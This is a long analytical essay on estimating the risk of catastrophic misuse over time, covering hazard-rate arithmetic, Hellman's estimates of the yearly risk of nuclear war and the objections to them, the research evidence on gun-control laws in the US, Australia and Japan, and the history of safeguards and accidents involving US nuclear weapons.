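If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the first decade adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the sum of the yearly rates, the second adds 0.05, the third 0.025, and so on. However long this continues, the sum never exceeds 0.2. The chance of never having an event is exp(−0.2), or about 82%, so the chance of ever having one is about 18%. More than half of that risk falls in the first ten years.

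In this example, there is some risk every year forever and no safeguard is perfect, yet the event will probably never happen. So even if every safeguard can fail and there is always more time, misuse need not be certain.

The improvement has to continue, though. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that if the yearly risk keeps falling by the same proportion, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk, but that it reaches 1 if the reductions themselves fade at a constant rate. Suppose people cut a 1% yearly risk by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on, with each percentage nine-tenths of the one before. The risk then settles at about 0.36% a year, which gives an even chance of war within about two centuries.

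The best argument for inevitability is therefore that human error and malice set a floor below which the hazard rate cannot fall. This is plausible, since nobody has reduced either to zero. But how long a disaster is likely to take depends on how high the floor is. A floor of 0.36% a year threatens people's grandchildren, while at one in a million a year it takes about 700,000 years to reach an even chance of disaster, and few people would give up a useful technology because of that.

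### What moves the rate

Hazard rates can fall because people learn, as the Los Alamos experimenters did when they moved their dangerous work behind remote controls. They can also fall because fewer people or states hold the technology, or because someone invents a better safeguard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that once a risky technology exists, further technical progress can bring protective inventions sooner. Progress also makes societies richer, and they will then pay more for safety. The paper concludes that halting progress is often not the safest course, because the existing danger continues in the meantime.

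The yearly chance of misuse can also rise, because a technology may spread to more holders or become cheaper to make, or the people guarding it may become less careful after years without trouble. Gross thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war has doubled since the end of the twentieth century. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), he blames a new arms race and the loss of nearly all the major disarmament agreements of the past 50 years, and he says nine more states are considering nuclear weapons. If he is right, compounding the old rate would have understated the danger.

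The length of time matters as much as the rate. James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara warned about an "indefinite" combination of weapons and fallible people. Any constant risk becomes a certainty over an endless period, so the two men's positions are hard to reconcile unless the risk keeps falling. The total risk can be much lower over a fixed period. Keeping the weapons for 20 more years at 1% a year and then giving them up carries about an 18% risk, the same as the rate that halves every decade.

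That comparison assumes that the risk drops to zero once the weapons are gone. But Hellman wrote in his early essay that even eliminating every nuclear weapon "would not alter the logic", because people would still know how to build them and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. On that view, not producing the weapons also carries a yearly chance of misuse, and the same calculation applies to it.

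### Hellman's estimate

In March 2008 Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative estimate of how often nuclear deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of retaliation, can be expected to fail. He estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war from any cause, including error, miscalculation and deliberate attack. To keep the work manageable, he considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, and broke it into four steps. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a handout for his students, explains each step.

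| Step | Estimate | Basis | Yearly chance up to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | History | 6% |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | History | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three starting events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, in 1962. Hellman called the result a lower bound because it left out every other way a nuclear war could start.

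The first two steps are based on very few cases. One crisis out of three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Hellman also knew before he started that Cuba had produced a crisis, which makes it an unrepresentative case for estimating a typical rate.

For the third step, Hellman relied on estimates from people who had lived through the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100. Hellman excluded Bundy's figure because American leaders had not known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and battlefield weapons around Cuba. If he had used it as the bottom of his range for this step, the low end of his final estimate would have been ten times smaller.

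Hellman later replaced the chain with a simpler argument, which he credits to James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war to the nearest power of ten. A rate of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would be less than 1 in 500. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* rejects 0.1% a year as too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. Given one major crisis in 66 years, Hellman would expect about 15 more in that time, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. This leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from about a third of a percent to 3%.

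Hellman's case against a 10% yearly risk of nuclear war is sound, but his case against 0.1% is weak. A rate of 0.1% a year implies a 63% chance of war within 1,000 years, so expecting at least one war in that time does not rule out that rate. If a 1% yearly risk came entirely from crises like the one in 1962, about two in three of them would have to end in nuclear war, a higher proportion than Kennedy's most pessimistic figure. So either most of the risk comes from other sources, such as false alarms and regional wars, or the true rate is nearer the bottom of Hellman's range.

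In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves gives one of the lower estimates, an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3% a year. He counts two major crises, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

Hellman acknowledges that his estimate is rough. In Hellman (2020), *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he says that most of the roughly 1,000 people he had informally polled agreed that 10% a year seemed too high and 0.1% too low. The poll suggests that many people share the intuition, but it provides no data on the risk itself. He argues that precision may not matter, since even 0.1% a year gives almost a 10% chance of destroying civilisation within a century.

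Hellman also knows that the rate isn't constant. He thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares the risk before the war in Ukraine, 1% a year, to one round of Russian roulette every 15 years, and estimates that the war raised it to about one round a year. At that rate there would be an even chance of nuclear war in less than four years. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the dangerous periods will come. This is a good reason to average over unpredictable peaks, but it doesn't show that the average will stay level for centuries.

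### The objections from Johns Hopkins

Hellman's chapter appeared in an Applied Physics Laboratory volume on assessing nuclear risk. Scouras, who wrote the volume's opening and closing chapters, disputes the step from a yearly rate to inevitability. In *Framing the Questions*, he agrees that if the yearly risk is constant and above zero, the cumulative probability approaches 100% given enough time, but in *Reflections* he doubts that this condition will hold. He calls projections of nuclear risk over a decade or more "inherently suspect" because the world changes too fast, and he thinks it improbable that the risk will never decline.

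This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", but it isn't a reason to worry less about the risk. If nobody can project the rate beyond ten years, nobody can count on it falling either. Over those ten years, Hellman's estimate of 1% a year still gives about a 10% chance of nuclear war.

Scouras also questions the method. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear power station by listing the ways its parts can fail, and they have data on how often pumps and valves break. But leaders in a crisis adapt to each other and may do things nobody has listed. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) states that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and in principle complete description of every path to the outcome. Hellman's Cuban chain describes only one. Scouras still sees value in tracing the paths, because doing so can reveal overlooked dangers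 even if nobody can put a probability on each step.

His third complaint is that the experts disagree too much. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0 to 100%. The survey reported the average, 29%, as a main finding, but Scouras thinks the spread is more informative. The experts may disagree partly because there are so few cases. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that nuclear use is too rare to give forecasters the data they normally use to test their accuracy.

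Compounding the average of several experts' guesses overstates the long-run risk when the experts disagree. Suppose the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99%. The average is 1%, but the chance of a war within a century is about 44%, well below the 63% that a known rate of 1% would give. If the low rate is the true one, the century will almost certainly be peaceful, and the high rate can't make up for that because the chance of war can't exceed 100%. Scouras instead concludes from the disagreement that nobody is entitled to feel confident that the risk is low.

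### What decades without a nuclear war can show

In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", as The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* recounts. No nuclear war has happened, either in that decade or in the decades since. A long record without disaster limits how high the yearly chance of disaster can have been.

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 1 in 20 when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which can serve as an upper limit. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the limit is about 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7% a year. A constant rate that high would make nuclear war about 98% likely within a century. But a rate of 0.01%, which gives 1% in a century, also fits the record. The absence of nuclear war rules out Snow's near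 certainty within a decade, but it is consistent with both Hellman's estimate and those of his most optimistic critics.

The limit is useful for testing other forecasts. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated the yearly chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 10–20%. If the rate had stayed at 10%, the chance of no such explosion in the next 19 years would have been about 14%. At 20%, it would have been between 1 and 2%. So the upper half of his range was probably too high from the start, or the danger has fallen since.

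A long record without nuclear war doesn't prove safety, though optimists sometimes treat it as proof. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How Confident Should a Nuclear Optimist Be?*, Hellman points to the space shuttle, which had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. By the same 1-in-20 test, 24 successes can't exclude a failure rate of 1 in 9. He adds that 64 years without nuclear use, the record at the time, justify optimism for only another 21 years at 95% confidence. The 21 years matches 64 ÷ 3, which is the average wait for a war at the highest rate that fits the record. At that rate, the chance of getting through 21 more years without a war would be a little over a third, not 95%.

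Near misses provide information about risk that a count of disasters leaves out. Before July 2000, no passenger had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a tyre failure that punctured a tank. Hellman wants analysts to study nuclear crises as they could have studied those earlier tyre failures. Andrew Bennett, another contributor to the Johns Hopkins volume, warns that secrecy makes the list of known close calls biased and incomplete. Bennett thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk but not give a precise figure.

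The past record is also harder to interpret for disasters large enough to kill everyone, because only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 worlds with a 3% yearly chance of such a disaster and another 1,000 with a 0.1% chance. After 81 years, about 85 of the first group and 920 of the second would be left. People in all of these surviving worlds would see a record with no such disaster. Their survival is still some evidence of safety, since far more of the safer worlds survive, but people dispute how much weight to give it.

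The problem is smaller for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them. It hardly arises for a terrorist nuclear attack on one city, so the fact that none has happened is ordinary evidence about the risk. Gun murders are common enough that researchers can count them each year and check whether the rate changes when gun laws change, so they don't have to infer the risk from an absence of cases.

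## What has gun control prevented, and what has it not?

Guns are hard to control because they are cheap and last for decades, and because civilians around the world own hundreds of millions of them. Governments have tried very different controls, and researchers have studied how gun deaths changed afterwards.

A government can intervene at five points. It can license gun makers and ban them from making some models. It can regulate sales, for example by requiring a criminal record check or a waiting period of a few days. It can decide who may own a gun, and revoke an owner's licence later. It can require owners to lock their guns away. And it can limit where people may carry guns and when they may fire them. Limits on manufacture are production control, and the rest are mostly access control.

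Limiting production reduces the number of guns slowly because guns last so long. *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), a review by the American research organisation RAND, quotes an estimate that there were 200 to 300 million privately owned guns in the United States in 2014. If nobody had made or imported another gun after that, and 1% of the remaining guns had broken or disappeared each year, half would still exist about 70 years later. Most American gun laws therefore deal with who can get a gun and what they can do with it.

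### Which American laws work

RAND published the fifth and last edition of its review in January 2026. It covers 18 types of law and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition (RAND, 2026).

The reviewers exclude studies that only compare states at a single point in time. A state with strict gun laws may have few suicides because few people there own guns, and RAND reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. The reviewers include only studies whose methods can separate the law's effect from such differences, usually by following death rates before and after the law changed.

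The reviewers then grade the evidence for each law's effect on each outcome. On the scale from the first edition, evidence is inconclusive if equally good studies disagree or the only study gives an unclear result. It is limited if one sound study finds a significant result, and moderate if two do and no equally good study contradicts them. The top grade, supportive, requires either three studies that find an effect in the same direction using at least two independent data sets, or one rigorous experiment. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) summarises the latest grades.

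| Point of control | Law | Grade and direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and sale | Ban on high-capacity magazines | Limited: fewer or less deadly mass shootings |
| Sale | Background checks by licensed dealers | Moderate: fewer gun homicides |
| Sale | Waiting periods | Moderate: fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides |
| Sale | Higher minimum age for buyers | Supportive: fewer gun suicides among young people |
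| Licensing | Permit needed to buy a gun | Limited: fewer homicides |
| Licensing | No guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | Moderate: fewer killings of partners |
| Storage | Child-access prevention | Supportive: fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young |
| Use | Carry permits for anyone who meets basic criteria | Supportive: more homicides |
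| Use | "Stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to kill in self-defence | Supportive: more homicides |

The grades reflect the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect, and they are relative to other research on guns. In the first edition, the reviewers warned that even the evidence they graded highest was far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

For most gun laws, the evidence about mass shootings is inconclusive because these shootings are too rare for researchers to detect a change, but the laws may still work. In 2018 RAND rated the evidence on whether background checks for private sales reduce gun homicides as inconclusive. By 2026 it had moderate evidence that such checks reduce total homicides. Small effects can matter even when they are hard to detect. RAND calculates that cutting American homicides by 1% would save more than 1,500 lives in a decade.

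Child-access prevention laws, which penalise adults who leave guns where children can get them, have some of the best evidence. Massachusetts has one of the strictest, which lets prosecutors charge an owner merely because a child could have reached the gun (The Trace, 2020). The size of these laws' effect is much less clear. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson point out in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* that the studies behind RAND's grade put the fall in gun deaths among young people anywhere from 10% or less to 76%. Their own analysis, which tests for bias by looking at outcomes the laws shouldn't affect, suggests that the laws have prevented fewer teenage suicides than earlier studies estimated.

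One reason may be that many owners don't change how they store their guns. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,264 gun owners, nearly a third of whom kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. After adjustment for other differences, only owners in the states with the strictest child access prevention laws were less likely to do this than owners in states with none.

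Gun-rights campaigners distrust the whole review. Lee Williams of the Second Amendment Foundation objects, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, that a foundation that favours gun control pays for it. This funding is a good reason to read the methods closely. But RAND paid for the first edition from its own income and supporters' donations, as Williams acknowledges, and that edition already gave child-access laws the top grade for preventing injuries to children.

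Several gun laws together may prevent more deaths than any one of them seems to alone. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, used four decades of data on deaths in all 50 states to estimate the joint effects of ten laws. Most of the laws had small and uncertain effects individually, but the researchers estimated that a state with the strictest combination would have 20% fewer gun deaths than one with the most permissive, with a plausible range of 4% to 33%. A 20% reduction would have meant about 70,000 fewer deaths between 2010 and 2020. The estimate could be wrong if an unmeasured factor affected both the laws and the deaths.

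Different types of gun law seemed to prevent different types of death. Restrictions on storage, carrying and use were associated with 20% fewer gun homicides. Restrictions on buying and owning guns were associated with 12% fewer gun suicides but made no clear difference to gun homicides, perhaps because few criminals buy from a shop. In a 2016 US Justice Department survey of prisoners who had a gun with them during their crime, only about one in ten had got it from a retail source. The lack of a clear effect on homicides is hard to reconcile with RAND's own grade for dealer background checks. Schell and colleagues' best estimate was that background checks raised gun homicides by 7%, although anything from a 7% fall to a 23% rise was plausible.

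None of the American laws in these studies greatly reduced the number of guns. Australia tried to do that.

### Australia after Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within 12 days, Australia's federal, state and territory governments approved the National Firearms Agreement. It banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, which reload themselves after each shot, with few exceptions. It also required every owner to have a licence, imposed a 28-day wait before a purchase and refused licences to anyone who had committed a violent crime in the previous five years. The government bought back about 640,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's total.

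Australia had unusually good conditions for a programme of this kind. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) note that every government involved agreed, and that officials made the changes quickly, consistently and competently. Australia also has no land border across which to smuggle replacement guns.

The clearest decline was in mass shootings. Australia had 13 shootings that killed at least five people besides the gunman between 1979 and 1996, and none in the next 20 years, according to the study described in Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths*. At the old rate, there would have been about 14 in those 20 years. If such shootings were independent of each other, the chance of having none at that rate would have been less than one in a million.

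Australia went from 13 mass shootings in 18 years to one in the next 22, in May 2018, when a man at Osmington in Western Australia shot dead six members of his family. That fall is hard to put down to luck, even though the shootings probably aren't independent, since several of the 13 came in 1987 alone. New Zealand, which kept many semi-automatic rifles legal, also had a long gap between mass shootings, from February 1997 to March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. But New Zealand has far fewer people, so a long gap there is less surprising.

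The effect on other gun deaths is harder to establish because they were already falling. Macquarie University reports that they fell by an average of 3% a year before the agreement and 5% a year afterwards. Over 20 years, that difference leaves the rate of gun deaths about a third lower than it would have been under the old trend. Gun suicides fell significantly faster after the agreement. Gun homicides also fell faster, but that change could be due to chance. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that both rates of decline at least doubled in the first decade.

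But suicides and homicides without guns were falling too, so something other than the gun laws may have been at work. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways and reached different answers:

- Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected the trends from before 1996 forward and compared them with what happened. Gun suicide was the only kind of death they thought the law might have affected.
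- Stuart Gilmour and colleagues, in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), compared gun deaths with deaths by other means. They found no additional fall in gun suicides among women, and among men the trend moved the wrong way.
- *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reviews work that compares Australia with a weighted mixture of other countries, chosen to match it before 1996. On that comparison, homicide fell and suicide didn't change significantly.

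Gilmour's comparison uses deaths by other means to estimate how gun deaths would have changed without the law. If new suicide-prevention programmes were reducing those other deaths in the late 1990s, an equally effective gun law could appear to have had no effect. The simple before-and-after comparison can instead overstate the law's effect by including deaths that those programmes prevented.

The starting date is also a problem. Victoria and some other states had already tightened their gun laws after mass shootings in Melbourne and Sydney between 1987 and 1991, according to *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020), a draft Australian government paper. If those laws were saving lives, the "before" period includes some of their benefit.

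Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, judge that the strongest evidence fits the claim that the agreement reduced mass shootings, gun suicides and killings of women. Given the disagreements, their judgment seems fair for mass shootings, reasonable for gun suicides and generous for homicide.

### Bondi Beach and the second buyback

On 14 December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police shot the father, Sajid Akram, dead. He legally owned six guns, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings*. The authorities had reviewed him and granted him a licence.

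By then, Australians owned more guns than they had before Port Arthur. The Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026) reported 4,113,735 guns, or more than four for each of the 929,741 licences. The population has grown by about half since 1996, so there are not necessarily more guns per person, but the total shows that people kept adding to the stock after the 1996 buyback's one-time reduction.

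Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a second national buyback within days of the attack. His government warned in *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme* that gun laws are "only as strong as the weakest state", but the states did not unite behind the buyback as they had in 1996. Queensland and Victoria had rejected it by August 2026, according to The New Daily's *Beleaguered gun buyback costly, inaction costlier*, while Western Australia had run its own. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined by December.

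New South Wales now limits recreational hunters to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters generally to ten. The state expects the new limits and reclassifications to affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24% of those on its register (the federal and state governments' *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*). In the buyback's first month, from 2 November, owners handed in 1,949 guns, or 0.7% of that number, and applied to hand in another 8,946. It is too early to call the buyback a failure, because only six police stations were taking guns in November, another 34 started on 1 December, and the scheme runs for a year (Grenfell Record's *Gun buyback program set for Grenfell in 2027*).

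The scheme might not have prevented the Bondi attack, since a limit of four guns still leaves enough for two attackers. The state's other reforms seem more relevant, especially tougher background checks and licences that expire after two years instead of five, because they give officials more chances to notice that a licence holder has become dangerous.

### Japan and homemade guns

Japan has come much closer than Australia to having no guns in private hands. A 1958 law bans possession, with exceptions for purposes such as hunting and target shooting. A shotgun buyer must attend a class, pass written and shooting tests, get a doctor's certificate of mental health and undergo a police background check. Civilians own about one gun for every 300 people, whereas the United States has more guns than people.

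Japanese police recorded ten shootings in 2021, one of them fatal, in a country of 125 million. The United States, with less than three times the population, had about 21,000 gun homicides that year. Strict gun laws can't account for the whole difference, because Americans kill each other without guns at several times Japan's total homicide rate. Japan would probably be safer even if both countries had the same gun laws.

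Japan controls access to guns so tightly that, for most citizens, the effect is nearly the same as not producing them. It isn't strictly an example of non-production, though, because its factories make hunting guns for export and its police and armed forces carry guns.

On 8 July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had made himself. Licensing and sales rules could not stop him, because he never applied for a licence or bought a finished gun. Abe's bodyguards also failed to shield him in the two or three seconds between the first shot, which missed, and the second.

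Nobody can misuse a gun that was never made. But once people know how guns work, anyone with a workshop who wants to hurt someone may be able to make one, so a country can close its gun shops and factories and still have a few guns. The number matters, though, and homemade guns have not made shootings common in Japan.

Homemade guns undermine gun control more in some countries than in others. In the United States, police reported about 20,000 suspected privately made guns to federal investigators in 2021, ten times as many as in 2016. Many came from kits that buyers finished at home, without a serial number or a background check. The US government responded by regulating many of these kits as guns, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Guns with 3D-printed parts are harder to regulate this way because the designs circulate as computer files and the printers have many lawful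 uses.

So far, homemade guns have often been worse than factory-made ones. In October 2019, a man with several homemade guns tried to massacre worshippers at a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The door held, his guns jammed repeatedly, and he killed two people outside. With reliable weapons, he would probably have killed more. Controls on gun production did not stop him from getting guns, but they seem to have made him less dangerous. This benefit will shrink if homemade guns improve.

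### "Guns don't kill people, people do"

After the Bondi shooting, Pauline Hanson, leader of Australia's One Nation party, said, "It wasn't the guns, it was the people behind the guns" (The New Daily). Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, opposed the gun buyback on similar grounds, saying that good people should be able to have weapons but terrorists and crooks should not (Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*).

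Hanson is right that somebody has to pull the trigger. People who want to ban guns also start from the fact that some people mean harm, but they conclude that nobody should have a gun. Crisafulli's rule would suit both sides if officials could tell in advance who would do harm with one. But Akram had a licence, and a person who is harmless when he buys a gun may be suicidal or violent ten years later.

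The slogan works as an objection to gun control only if people without guns would kill just as often by other means. Data on assaults are strong evidence against this claim, known as the substitution objection. *Hospital Costs and Fatality Rates of Traumatic Assaults by Mechanism* found that about 15% of the Americans who reached hospital after a gun assault died there. It also cites earlier research in which people who had been shot were more than seven times as likely to die as people injured with a knife, and estimates that attackers may switch weapons in up to 30% of cases.

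Suppose a law prevents 100 shootings that would have killed 15 people, and 30 of the attackers use a knife instead. At a seventh of the fatality rate of shootings, the knife attacks would kill fewer than one person. Even if all 100 attackers switched to knives, about two people would die.

This somewhat overstates the benefit of gun control, because people determined to kill may choose guns for that reason, and would be deadlier with a knife than the average knife attacker. But if all of them switched to knives and were half as deadly as with guns, seven or eight of the 15 people would still survive.

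The objection is stronger for suicide, since someone acting alone can try again or choose another method. But many suicidal crises pass quickly, most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, and attempts with a gun are far more often fatal than attempts by most other means. A locked cabinet or a week's wait can therefore save someone's life even if it doesn't prevent an attempt.

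The evidence is mixed on whether gun laws reduce suicides overall or lead people to use other methods. Schell and colleagues found that stricter American laws were associated with fewer suicides overall, and that this fall was only somewhat smaller than the fall in gun suicides. But *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* lists several Canadian studies in which gun suicides fell after new laws and other suicides rose, including one of teenagers in which the total didn't change. In New South Wales, gun suicides among men fell by about 5% a year between 1978 and 2017 while suicides by hanging rose by nearly 3% a year, according to the figures in *Method-Specific Suicide Mortality Trends in Australian Men from 1978 to 2017*. Those are averages over 40 years, so they can't show whether the 1996 law caused anyone to switch methods. Japan has hardly any guns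 but a higher suicide rate than the United States.

Some evidence against substitution is also weaker than it looks. In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) studied "red flag" laws, which let a court temporarily remove guns from someone in crisis. They estimated that the laws prevented 675 gun suicides in four states without measurably increasing other suicides. The laws may well have helped, but they can't have helped that much, because the estimated fall of 3.79 gun suicides per 100,000 people is larger than the average rate in those states' counties, which was 2.1.

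Some people do switch methods, probably more in suicide than in assault. But the objection holds only if nearly everyone switches to an equally deadly method, and the American evidence is against that.

### Guns for self-defence

Gun control can also cause deaths if it disarms people who would have used a gun to protect themselves. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* cites a 2023 survey in which 72% of American gun owners gave protection as a major reason for owning a gun. RAND adds that there has been little rigorous research on how gun laws affect people's ability to defend themselves. We can therefore learn much more from its grades about the deaths that gun laws prevent than about any they cause.

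Nobody knows how often Americans use guns in self-defence. Estimates run from under 100,000 times a year to about 2.5 million. The low figures come from a government survey that asks about self-defence only if people say they were victims of a crime, so it misses those who scared off an intruder and don't consider themselves victims. The high figures come from surveys that ask everyone, so even a small share of false answers can greatly inflate them. If one adult in a hundred wrongly says yes, the national estimate rises by about 2.6 million cases.

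Even an accurate count of defensive gun uses wouldn't show how many lives guns save, because some of the people who used a gun would have escaped unharmed anyway, and some had started the fight. Carry laws offer an indirect test. RAND's evidence is that homicides rise when states make carry permits easier to get, whereas they should fall if armed citizens deterred or stopped more killings than they caused.

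That result is an average over a whole state, so some people could still be safer with a gun. A woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her may be one of them, especially if she lives an hour from the nearest police station. If so, having to wait ten days to buy the gun or keep it locked away would make her less safe.

If nobody produced guns, people would have less need for them. A shopkeeper who keeps a pistol because robbers have pistols would have less reason to keep it if they didn't. But a gun also lets a weak person hold off a strong, unarmed attacker, and without guns weaker people would lose that protection.

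## What has control of nuclear weapons prevented, and what has it not?

Nine governments own all of the world's nuclear weapons, an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026 according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual count by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Nuclear weapons should be easier to control than guns, because there are few owners to watch and building a weapon requires a scarce material. But the controls have to work far better, because one failure could destroy a city or start a war.

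### The safeguards on existing weapons

The United States at first stored each bomb's fissile core separately, in a vault with a bank-style door that nobody could open alone. Later weapons were sealed with the core already inside. A separate vault for the core could no longer protect these weapons, so designers put safeguards inside them (Crawford, 2023).

Coded locks are meant to stop misuse by keeping a weapon from arming unless someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with a single young American sentry guarding them, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes such measures as meant to "prevent or delay unauthorized use". A thief with enough time might defeat the lock or cut out the fissile material, so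 the delay gives soldiers time to get the weapon back.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may work on a nuclear weapon alone. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against a lone saboteur and gives a second person the chance to notice a mistake. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, so neither the locks nor the rule would stop a president from misusing the weapons.

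Other features prevent accidental explosions. To set off a nuclear explosion, a bomb's chemical explosive has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. American weapons are "one-point safe", which means that if a bullet or a fire sets off the explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT is at most one in a million. Newer weapons also have a "strong link", a switch that stays open until it receives a signal too complex for a stray current to reproduce. They pair it with a "weak link", a part needed for detonation that fails in a fire before the heat can damage the strong link. According to a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, not every warhead has every such feature, because designers trade safety against performance.

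Early-warning checks are meant to stop leaders from retaliating against an attack that isn't happening. American officers compare data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which track the missile. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes three conferences that an alarm then has to pass through. Duty officers discuss it in the first, more senior officers assess the threat in the second, and only the third includes the president.

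### How people have weakened and rescued them

Locks meant to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can also delay an authorized launch. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, said the US Air Force set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid such a delay. The Air Force has denied this. Britain's air force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like that of a bicycle lock, and no code, until it retired them in 1998.

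On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts the potential blast at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The breakup pulled out the pins that a crew would pull to release a bomb deliberately. One bomb then behaved as if someone had dropped it on a target, opening its parachute and going through most of the steps towards detonation.

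Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013), he was correcting a popular account that had overstated the bomb's power. Jones counted three failures among four safety devices, in a memo quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2013), while Baum and colleagues give five out of six. On either count, one device was left. The devices gave less protection than their number suggested because several of them responded to the same event, the break-up of the aircraft, which made it a common-cause failure.

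Round-the-clock flights with nuclear weapons continued for another seven years. A second bomber crashed in Spain in 1966, and the Pentagon stopped the flights only after the 1968 crash near Thule in Greenland. The Pentagon's list of serious accidents with American nuclear weapons, published in 1981, has 31 accidents from 1950 to 1968 and one from 1969 to 1980. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 20 in the later period. A fall that large is good evidence that flying fewer armed bombers prevented accidents, even though officials decided what went on the list.

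Early-warning systems have had common-cause failures too. In November 1961, American bomber headquarters lost contact with the radar at Thule and the air defence command in Colorado at the same moment, which looked like the start of an attack. Crews prepared for take-off. A bomber over Greenland contacted the radar station and found it intact. One faulty telephone switch had cut both links, because the phone company hadn't built the separate circuits it was supposed to.

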